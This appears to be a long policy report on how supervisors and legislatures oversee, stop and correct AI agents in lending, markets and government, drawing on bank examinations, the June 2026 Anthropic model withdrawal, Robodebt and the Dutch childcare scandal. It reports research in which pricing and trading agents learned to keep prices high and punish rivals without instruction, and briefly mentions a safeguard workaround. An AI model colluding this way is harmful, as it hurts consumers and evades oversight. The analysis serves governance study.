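| Acting | 12 years from the rule to a complete audit trail | No effective action before the run |

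The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also criticised weaker rules for banks of this size and a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Examiners had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them. Faster work on the agreement in late 2022 might not have saved the bank, because rising rates had already done most of the damage. Supervisors had better opportunities to intervene during the 2020 and 2021 examinations.

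More legibility would have added little, because the bank's published accounts for the end of 2022 already showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, against about $16 billion of equity. Gambacorta and colleagues note that supervisors also need the will and ability to act, which depend on a clear mandate, independence, accountability, adequate resources and legal protection. A supervisor with perfect logs of a lender's agents could fail in the same way if its staff had to build an irrefutable case before ordering a change.

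### How quickly examination findings lose value

Supervisors can also act on outdated findings. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) measured how long the confidential information from a bank examination stays useful. They used the ratings that American examiners gave banks between 1989 and 1995, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

*How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) explains a method for measuring how long the results of a bank examination remain useful. One statistical model predicted a bank's new rating from its latest financial reports alone. A second also used the rating from the previous examination and the time since then. As long as the second model predicted better, the old examination still provided information that the financial reports did not. On average, this advantage lasted 6 to 12 quarters, but for banks rated 3 or worse it lasted only 3 to 6. Examination information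 also became outdated faster in 1990 and 1991, when the industry was in difficulty.

These periods are upper limits, after which supervisors learned almost nothing new from the old rating. Hirtle and Lopez concluded that the yearly examinations required by US law were reasonable. Nobody seems to have measured how long such information stays useful for AI-run operations, where it could go out of date much sooner.

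If the hypothetical lender updates its agents every two weeks and the examination report arrives three months after the visit, the report would describe a system about six versions old. By the next yearly visit, the lender would have made 26 updates.

How much this matters depends on the finding. If each update has a probability $c$ of making a finding untrue, the chance that it still holds after $k$ updates is

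$$(1-c)^k.$$

If $c$ were 10 per cent for a measured error rate, the finding would have a 53 per cent chance of still being true when the report arrived, six updates later, and a 6 per cent chance a year after the visit, after 26 updates. A finding that the lender keeps no record of model versions would last longer, because a software update rarely fixes a management problem. If $c$ were 1 per cent for that finding, it would have a 94 per cent chance of still being true when the report arrived and a 77 per cent chance a year after the visit. Examiners could therefore keep long visits for the lender's management and controls, and repeat their tests of the agents after each important update.

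### What AI agents add

The programs in the flash crash followed rules that people had written. AI agents can react just as fast to a much wider range of information, including news and rumours, and can do more than trade. Suppose 1,000 companies each keep $40 million at a bank and let agents manage their cash. If a worrying story about the bank appeared, the agents could try to move $40 billion within minutes, without any finance director's involvement.

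The agents could also react alike. Suppose each agent has a 5 per cent chance of leaving because of a false rumour. If they judge independently, about 50 companies will leave and the bank will lose about $2 billion, which it can probably pay. If all the agents use the same model and reach the same judgement, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody leaves and a 5 per cent chance that the bank loses all $40 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only the second threatens the bank. A supervisor who examined only one company's agent couldn't tell the two cases apart, because its chance of leaving is 5 per cent in both.

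Pricing and trading programs can also learn to coordinate without communicating. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices and tried to increase their own profits. Two competing programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices, though nobody had instructed them to do this. In the main version of the experiment, the share of extra profit earned fell from about 85 per cent with two firms to 64 with three and 56 with four.

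Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market that hardly changed, so critics doubted that the result would carry over to real firms. Later evidence makes the result harder to dismiss. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer adoption from pricing patterns. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that agents based on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

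In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behaviour in simulated securities markets. Trading programs with private information learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their joint profits high. Some did so because they had learned to punish rivals. Others abandoned aggressive strategies after a few bad results because of a flaw in how they learned.

This kind of coordination is hard for a supervisor to notice because prices may be steady and the firms may exchange no messages. It is also hard to punish because competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and these programs may never make one.

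### Periodic reports and continuous observation

The EU's AI Act relies largely on information that companies prepare before a system goes on the market. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that such information can be accurate when filed and still miss what matters most about an agent. An agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and the people it deals with, all of which can change after the company files. Companies must update their risk assessments and technical documentation, but they can generally do so through periodic reports, which may also miss how the agent behaves in use.

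Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much an AI agent's performance can depend on its setting. Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt was unprofitable, but an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An accurate report on the trial at Anthropic would have misled readers about how the system would perform at the *Journal*.

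The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. That should help with sudden failures, but less with an agent that slowly becomes more likely to refuse good applicants, because the lender might never identify an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore recommend ongoing visibility into how agents behave, which they acknowledge requires staff and technical infrastructure as well as better rules.

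Supervisors have started to ask banks more questions between regular reports. The American inquiries about autonomous systems are one example. In October 2026, Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. People familiar with the supervisors' thinking said the supervisors feared that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months, which could be before the next annual examination. Extra questions can help supervisors notice problems sooner, though they still rely on what banks report about themselves.

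### Ways to shorten the lag

Continuous data feeds mainly help supervisors notice changes. Suppose the hypothetical lender normally approves 50 per cent of its 10,000 daily applications. If the applicants are similar from day to day, chance will usually move the daily rate by less than one percentage point, so a jump to 52 per cent would stand out the next morning. If that rise lasted two weeks, it would add only about 0.3 points to the quarterly average, which could easily pass for an ordinary change in the applicants.

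A feed could be limited to a few daily totals for each version of the agent, as long as the lender kept the full logs for examiners who wanted to investigate. This would cost far less than a system like the consolidated audit trail. But a feed would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because the longest delay there came after examiners had recorded the problem.

Automatic trading halts remove most of the delay in deciding and acting, because officials or exchanges choose the trigger in advance. They work best when the problem quickly shows up in a reliable number, such as a price, and a short pause in trading does little harm.

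Halts can also cause problems. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* recounts that on 24 August 2015, E-Mini futures hit their 5 per cent limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m., just before the stock market opened. SPY then opened 5.2 per cent down. Nearly 1,300 automatic halts in individual shares and funds followed that day. Traders struggled to value funds when they could not trade some of the shares the funds held, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. An authority that adds halts to one market therefore has to consider the markets connected to it. Halts also do not stop programs that have learned to keep prices steadily too high.

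Rules stated as outcomes can stay in force when the technology changes. A law might require that no more than 1 in 1,000 of a lender's refusals contradict its credit policy. That rule would apply to every version of the lender's AI agent, and to whatever replaced it, without an amendment. However, the supervisor would have to measure the outcome, and some people would be wrongly refused loans before it could show a breach. For pricing programs, a competition authority would also have to know what the competitive price should have been, which is often the main point in dispute.

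Limiting how often a firm can make major updates would help its supervisor keep pace. If the lender could make them only once a quarter, an examination report that took three months would be about one version out of date instead of six. But the limit could also delay improvements and repairs, so it would need an exception for urgent fixes.

A gradual launch would probably be cheaper. The lender could first use a new version for 5 per cent of applications. The faulty update that produced 200 bad loans a day would then produce about ten, and the lender could compare the two versions' decisions before using the new one more widely. American medical regulators already offer another compromise, which lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application.

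For a lender, a gradual launch and a small daily feed seem the best place to start, because both limit the damage while the supervisor works out what happened. Fast markets also need automatic halts, because no official can make a useful decision in five seconds.

### Supervisory staffing

All these measures need people to set the limits, read the data and follow up. Lopez recounts that in the early to mid-1980s some American agencies cut bank examinations from about one a year to one every two years so they could employ fewer examiners. When more banks got into trouble later in the decade, the agencies had to hire again.

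The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the Federal Reserve's own supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. Assets per supervisor rose by about 41 per cent. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would reduce its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 per cent, from nearly 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. The plan did not directly cover examiners at the regional Reserve Banks. Earlier that year, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had planned to cut about a fifth of its workforce.

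More staff would not necessarily shorten the lag. Silicon Valley Bank had enough examiners to produce 31 findings, and a larger team might have spent longer seeking agreement. But a smaller team can follow up on fewer warnings, and AI-run operations will probably produce more warnings.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most advanced general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140, and only some of them worked on enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, which had about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for these models wanted 200 people to implement the EU's AI Act, half of them in the AI safety unit.

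Low pay makes it hard to hire that many staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in leading AI companies' European offices. Even the AI Office's best-paid senior specialist could therefore earn more in the lowest-paid equivalent job at the UK institute, which is also in the public sector.

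## Stopping or correcting an operation run by AI agents

A supervisor may find a fault quickly and have enough staff to deal with it, yet still be unable to stop the agents that cause it. The law usually lets it order a lender to stop using them, but if 10,000 people a day apply for loans and nobody else can decide their applications, the order itself will do harm. An order to switch a system off is therefore credible only if the service can continue without it. An authority with complete logs and good tests can still lack the ability to intervene, which is a separate part of state capacity.

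The faulty update makes the hypothetical lender's agents approve 200 loans a day that they should refuse. Doing the agents' work by hand would take about 417 people, but the lender has only 25 credit officers, who could decide 600 applications a day at 20 minutes per application. Switching the agents off would prevent the 200 bad loans a day but leave 9,400 applicants a day without an answer. After 12 working days, 112,800 applications would be waiting. A supervisor facing that choice will probably let the agents run while the lender looks for a repair, and a lender that expects this has less reason to fix the fault quickly.

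The fallback can include older software as well as people. If an older credit-scoring program could decide seven in ten applications, staff would have to decide the other 3,000 a day, which would take 125 people. The payment agent is easier to replace because it follows a single rule. If clerks needed two minutes for each of its 5,000 daily payments, 21 of them could do its work. The riskiest agent is not always the hardest to switch off, so a supervisor should know these figures for each important agent before having to give an order.

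### Five ways to intervene

A lender's supervisor will usually want the mildest measure that works, and even mild measures need preparation.

The mildest measure is to make the lender correct past decisions, which doesn't change how it makes future ones. Suppose that for 90 days the credit bureau kept listing loans that had been paid off, and the lender refused 450,000 applications in that time. Reviewing them all by hand would take 150,000 hours. If the lender had stored the credit reports, it could compare them with corrected ones and might find 2,000 refusals that depended on a paid-off loan, which staff could review in 667 hours. An applicant who had since borrowed $4,000 elsewhere, at an interest rate ten percentage points higher, would have a claim for up to $400 a year.

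A supervisor can also restrict what the agents may do. If the supervisor required an officer's approval for loans above $10,000, and these made up 5 per cent of applications, 21 officers could handle the resulting 500 cases a day. Requiring approval for all 5,000 loans the agents want to make a day would take about 208 officers. The lender could enforce the limit with a fixed program between the agent and the payment system.

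The obvious remedy for a faulty update is to return to an earlier version, provided the lender has kept the old instructions and tools and the supplier still offers the old model. This also brings back the old version's faults. If that version wrongly refused ten applicants a day, the lender would be replacing 200 bad loans with ten wrongful refusals, which is a clear improvement but still leaves errors to fix. Returning to the old version doesn't help if the fault is in the credit bureau's data.

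Switching to another provider takes longer to prepare. cloudmagazin (2026) recommends that firms have at least two models for each use, test both regularly, and use software that lets them change the model in a setting. Even then, the replacement will decide some cases differently. If the two models disagreed on 6 per cent of applications, 600 people a day would get a different answer after the switch. The lender could review 300 of these disagreements in 100 hours to learn which model was right more often, but it should do so before an emergency.

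Suspension is the most severe measure. The lender has to revoke every password and payment authority the agents hold, and find out what each agent was doing when it stopped. Otherwise an applicant may have a letter promising a loan that the lender never pays out. The OCC's framework covers this under resilience.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many firms' fallback could depend on the same company as the system it replaces. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, and the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, served more than 80 per cent of firms. Of the firms that used Google's cloud, 88 per cent also used Google's AI models, so a single dispute or failure could cut them off from both.

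These figures measure use, not dependence. DeepSeek, whose models 15 per cent of firms used, publishes its weights, so a lender with enough computing power could keep a copy on its own machines that no supplier could withdraw. To measure dependence, an authority would have to ask firms which functions would stop if a supplier withdrew its model. Only 18 per cent of the authorities surveyed collected any data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

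*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, June 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's digital resilience rules. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which attribute supplier concentration to the nature of AI provision, since alternatives can be scarce for both models and computing power.

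The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that a system may not be resilient even if each firm in it is. Suppose 50 lenders each have a backup plan that relies on a contract with the same agency for 417 temporary credit officers. Each plan looks sound to an examiner who reads it alone, but if the lenders' shared AI supplier fails, they will ask the agency for 20,850 people in total.

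### Losing the people who could take over

Staff who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to do it. The Cambridge survey called this "collective forgetting" and grouped it with the loss of human oversight. Sixty per cent of traditional financial institutions named this combined category as a leading risk, compared with 42 per cent of authorities. The institutions may worry more because they still have these skills to lose and know better than the authorities which people could still do the work. But these figures reflect opinions, and because the survey combined the two risks, they don't show how many respondents were thinking of lost skills.

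Suppose the lender had 417 credit officers when it introduced agents, moved them all to other work, and replaced none of the 15 per cent who left each year. After five years, the lender would have about 185 people left who had ever decided an application, most badly out of practice. Officers could stay in practice by deciding 100 randomly chosen applications a month without seeing the agents' answers. This would take 33 hours a month, and the lender could also use the results to check the agents.

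### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can have an AI model switched off. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a Commerce Department order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to the models, wherever the person was and even if they worked for Anthropic.

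The government's order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the workaround minor because other public models could do the same things, but it trained a new filter against the technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

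Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the department had often sent similar private letters to restrict computer chip exports, but never one so broad. The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Firms that relied on the models therefore had little basis for deciding whether to wait or switch suppliers.

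Few organisations have published accounts of how the withdrawal affected them. Cosmic, a software company whose customers run AI agents on its platform, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, with no downtime. This is a supplier's account of its own service, but it is plausible because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

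The episode was an easy test in other ways too. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone can have built an essential service on it. British banks still lacked access to Mythos shortly before the order, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Cosmic's system picks a replacement model from the same provider, so it would have found none if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. An agent that keeps running on a weaker model may also make different decisions, which wouldn't appear in a record of downtime.

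Returning to the restored model was not simple either. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses to expect changes to safeguards and access. Anthropic acknowledged that its new filter would block more harmless requests during routine programming, and that Opus 4.8 would answer those instead. A lender switching back would have to retest its agents before relying on them.

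The main lesson for supervisors outside the United States is that a foreign government can stop a system they oversee without consulting them. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research nonprofit, told CX Today that hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose services they need without notice or a right of appeal (*Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). Figueiredo (2026) reported that by 1 July officials at the Bank of England and the FCA were questioning whether existing rules could deal with increasingly autonomous systems.

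### Supervising the suppliers

A bank can make a supplier keep an old model available, or give notice before withdrawing it, only if their contract says so. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial authorities direct powers over critical third-party providers, the outside companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

The EU's regime is part of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical, including cloud, data centre and network providers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers*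 puts the staff for this work at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company.

The EU authorities can demand information, inspect a provider's premises and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. If it rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. That order has the same weakness as an order to the hypothetical lender, on a far larger scale. Supervisors could not credibly order hundreds of banks to stop using a cloud service if the banks had no alternative.

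Britain's critical third parties regime began in January 2025, but the Treasury did not make its first designations until July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists the four companies as subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and says more designations are expected. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators can require information, direct a provider to act, and restrict the services it sells to financial firms. British and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their work, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

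Neither regime appears to have designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026, so neither has a record of intervening against one. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected such developers to come under DORA's direct oversight. Supervisors could then press a developer to keep old versions running for a fixed period and to help customers move elsewhere, but they could not have reversed the American order of 12 June. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have even over American-owned cloud companies.

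### Who answers for a model the firm cannot inspect

Financial regulators have long held that a firm is responsible for the services it sells, whoever built the technology. The firm remains responsible even when regulators oversee its suppliers directly. Respondents to the Cambridge survey disagreed about who should be primarily accountable when AI causes harm, roughly in line with their own interests.

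| Who should be primarily accountable | Authorities | Financial firms | AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated financial firm | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Firm and supplier, by shared or joint liability | 9% | 22% | 24% |
| The supplier directly | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| It depends on the case | 29% | 35% | 39% |

The difference between shared and joint liability matters to customers. Suppose a faulty model costs a lender's customers $1 million and the supplier is 70 per cent to blame. Under shared liability, the customers could recover $300,000 from the lender and would have to pursue the supplier for the rest. Under joint liability, they could recover the full amount from the lender, which could then claim $700,000 from the supplier.

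In practice, deciding case by case often means following the contract, and a small lender has little power to negotiate its terms with a large AI company. In a passage quoted by The Standard, the survey's researchers admit that it becomes harder to hold the firm accountable when a supplier provides and manages a more autonomous system.

The authorities' position is still the better starting point, because a lender can control much without seeing inside the model. It chooses the supplier, tests the agent, limits its permissions and decides whether to keep a fallback. If the supplier changed the model overnight without notice and refusals rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the lender could see the extra 1,000 refusals the next morning. The lender should answer to its customers in any case, and the supplier should reimburse it for damage that the lender could not reasonably have prevented. A lender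 that took a month to notice the change would have a weak claim for most of the cost.

### Signs that a shutdown plan exists only on paper

Staffing is the easiest sign to check. If the plan relies on 417 people and the lender employs 25 credit officers, the examiner can ask where the other 392 would come from, how soon they could start, and when each last decided an application. A plan that lists people who have left, or that assumes new staff will work at full speed on their first day, has probably never been tried.

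Technical gaps are a little harder to find. The backup model may run on the same cloud as the main one, or come from the same developer under another product name. The plan may list an earlier version of the model that the supplier deleted months ago. Staff may have a switch that stops the credit agents but leaves their payment passwords working. The contract may not cover what happens if a government orders the supplier to withdraw a model, and cloudmagazin advises firms to get exit terms and deadlines in writing. The plan also works only in office hours if night staff need a committee's approval to use the switch.

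The supervisor would learn more from a drill than from the document. It could have the lender take 500 of one day's applications away from the agents without warning. At 20 minutes per application, 21 officers should finish them in a day. If each application takes 35 minutes, a full replacement would need 729 people instead of the planned 417.

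## How legislatures oversee regulators and agencies that use AI

A democratic legislature has to check how a supervisor uses a power as great as ordering a bank to switch off its AI agents. It also oversees the agencies that pay benefits and collect taxes, many of which now use AI themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a US government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", which roughly means that they affect people's rights or safety. A committee that held two half-day hearings a week for 30 weeks a year would need more than seven years to hold one on each of the 445.

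### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators could not follow agencies in detail before AI either. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways they coped. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, to find violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or the legislature. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress mostly relied on fire alarms, that this was sensible because patrols use up time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and that critics had mistaken it for neglect of oversight.

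The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual hearings on agency budgets as an example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is from 2014, when journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals. Congress then investigated and passed a law. Patrols can also work. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

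Other institutions help legislatures with both methods. Courts and tribunals settle individual disputes, ombudsmen investigate complaints and can open their own inquiries, and audit offices examine agencies on the legislature's behalf.

Oversight gets harder when the firm and the agency both use AI. Suppose the woman whom the lender refused on 3 March complains to the regulator, whose AI tool relies on the same outdated credit report. She then writes to her representative, who asks the regulator and is told that it has already reviewed the case. The lender, the regulator and the representative have all dealt with the refusal without checking whether she still had a car loan.

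Fire-alarm oversight also depends on enough people complaining for somebody to notice a pattern. If a benefits agency's AI agents decide a million claims a year and get 1 in 1,000 wrong, they will wrong 1,000 people. If one in 50 of those people complains to a member of the US House of Representatives, the 435 members will receive 20 complaints in total, and most will receive none.

AI could also produce too many complaints. The US Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 comments when it revised a single number in an air quality standard, according to Caputo. If AI tools made complaining almost effortless, agencies would probably use AI to sort the complaints, and which complaints reached a person would depend on software. An ombudsman could guard against this by reading a random sample of the complaints the software filtered out.

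A court ruling may settle fewer cases than it used to when an agency uses AI agents. If a fixed program applies an unlawful rule, one judgment can settle thousands of cases, but an agency that uses AI agents could reply that the mistake affected only one claimant, or that it has since updated the model.

Audit offices are probably in the best position to oversee agencies' use of AI, because they can sample an agency's decisions without waiting for anyone to complain. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies used and found that only three met its basic requirements. But audit offices also have to choose what to review. If each review took 1,000 hours, covering all 445 high-impact American uses of AI would occupy about 276 auditors for a year.

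### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015 to recover welfare benefits that the government thought it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the benefits.

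Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though every report was true.

The scheme lasted until November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

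Several institutions could have stopped Robodebt much earlier. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared. After the scheme began, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government continued the scheme.

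By the end of 2016, people who had received the letters, their advocates and journalists had made the problem public. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme until it had fixed the unfairness, but could not compel it to.

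Robodebt ran for 31 months after the Ombudsman cleared it. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid helped two people challenge their debts in court. The government also asked its Solicitor-General for an opinion that year, and he advised in September that aspects of income averaging were unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman log all communications with an agency under investigation. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and that the tribunal that reviews social security decisions publish its important first-instance rulings. If those rulings had been public, legislators could have seen how often income averaging failed before the tribunal.

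### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal lasted longer, from 2004 to 2019. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024) describes how the tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

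For some of this period, a statistical model scored applications for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores. But much of the harm came from how officials and judges interpreted the law. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €100 might have had to repay all of it.

In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 parents. Reporting by the broadcaster RTL brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018, according to DutchNews (2024). The newspaper *Trouw* and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, also helped to expose it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the scandal, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned in January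 2021.

A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), was more critical of parliament itself. It concluded that members had passed poor laws, failed to repair them, and helped to drive the tough policy on fraud. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". Fire-alarm oversight does little good when the legislators who should respond to complaints support the policy causing the harm.

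The state has also had trouble identifying its victims. By January 2024, 68,376 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 33,335 as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 people had received €30,000 or more without being real victims. If that is right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million.

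### What carries over to AI agents

Both systems were much simpler than an AI agent. Robodebt's central rule fits in one sentence, and anyone with a set of payslips could show where it went wrong. Oversight failed mainly because officials withheld information, ministers wanted savings, and the people affected had to prove their innocence. Explainable AI would not have prevented either scandal, and using AI agents would not remove any of these problems.

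An agent might have avoided Robodebt's mistake by reading the payslips, noticing that the person had worked only half the year, and closing the case. But agents' errors may be harder to challenge as a group. Every debt that rested only on averaging was unlawful for the same reason, so the claimants could bring a class action. If agents wrongly refused 433,000 people for dozens of different reasons, lawyers might have no common rule to attack, and legislators would need an error rate from a random sample to see the scale of the problem.

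### Arguments about government by agents

*The Agentic State*, a 2025 white paper by former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves and colleagues, proposes redesigning public administration around AI agents. People would set goals and limits, and agents would do much of the work of delivering services and checking compliance. Someone who lost a job might receive benefits the same day without filling in a form. This is a serious argument, because slow agencies also harm people. But Robodebt also had a clear goal, to recover overpayments, and its designers ignored a legal limit on how to pursue it.

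Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to scrutinise. In Caputo's account, governments since the nineteenth century have needed experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public cannot understand what the experts do. Overseers therefore check whether an agency followed the right procedure instead of whether its decision was sound, and the procedures accumulate until they are also hard to understand.

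Caputo proposes making agencies' work and their AI systems easier to understand. Congressional staff could ask an AI tool which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how different assumptions would change it. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If a change to a model effectively changed the rule it applies, a new legal process would be required. Courts would base deference on whether an agency had audited its systems to a set standard, rather than on its general expertise.

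He thinks AI is most promising for high-volume decisions such as benefit claims, where correcting one system improves every later case, and most dangerous for choices between competing values, where it could make a political decision look like a technical one.

Robodebt is a useful test of this proposal. A tool that searched only the cabinet proposal could not have revealed the averaging, because officials had left it out. A tool with access to the tribunal's rulings might have detected within months that claimants kept winning on the same point. Deferring to audits is riskier. If courts had deferred to the Ombudsman's finding of April 2017, they would have protected the scheme on the basis of an investigation that officials had misled. Caputo also accepts that AI cannot make unwilling legislators oversee an agency, and their unwillingness was much of the problem in the Netherlands.

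Another proposal would have the legislature approve major government uses of AI before they begin. German law already has a limited version of this, under which an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if a statute or regulation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Requiring approval in advance forces a public debate while a system is still easy to change, and it gives courts something definite to enforce.

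But approval is a useful check only if the people giving it know what they are approving. Robodebt went to the cabinet committee as one of 51 budget proposals from a single portfolio, which gave ministers little time to notice an omission. A legislature that had to approve all 445 high-impact uses would probably give them about as little attention. And if an agency updated its agents every two weeks, the approved version would soon be replaced. It would make more sense for the legislature to approve powers, such as raising a debt or stopping a benefit without human review, and to let each approval expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it.

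In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of two opposite dangers from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at every kind of decision. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan", with so much capacity for surveillance and control that society can no longer restrain it. Or private actors could gain more from AI than the state does, leaving an "absent Leviathan" that has lost the ability to govern them, which Mann calls infrastructural power.

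Their argument is about possible futures, but the Dutch and Australian cases make the first danger easier to picture. Officials can refuse an order, warn a journalist or give evidence to an inquiry. An agency that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would have fewer people who could do so. The second danger is a reason to use some AI in government, since a benefits agency with only human staff could struggle against fraudsters who each run 1,000 agents. Legislators therefore have to increase their own capacity along with the agencies', for example by funding engineers at the audit office whenever they fund AI agents elsewhere.

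### The United States and Australia in late 2026

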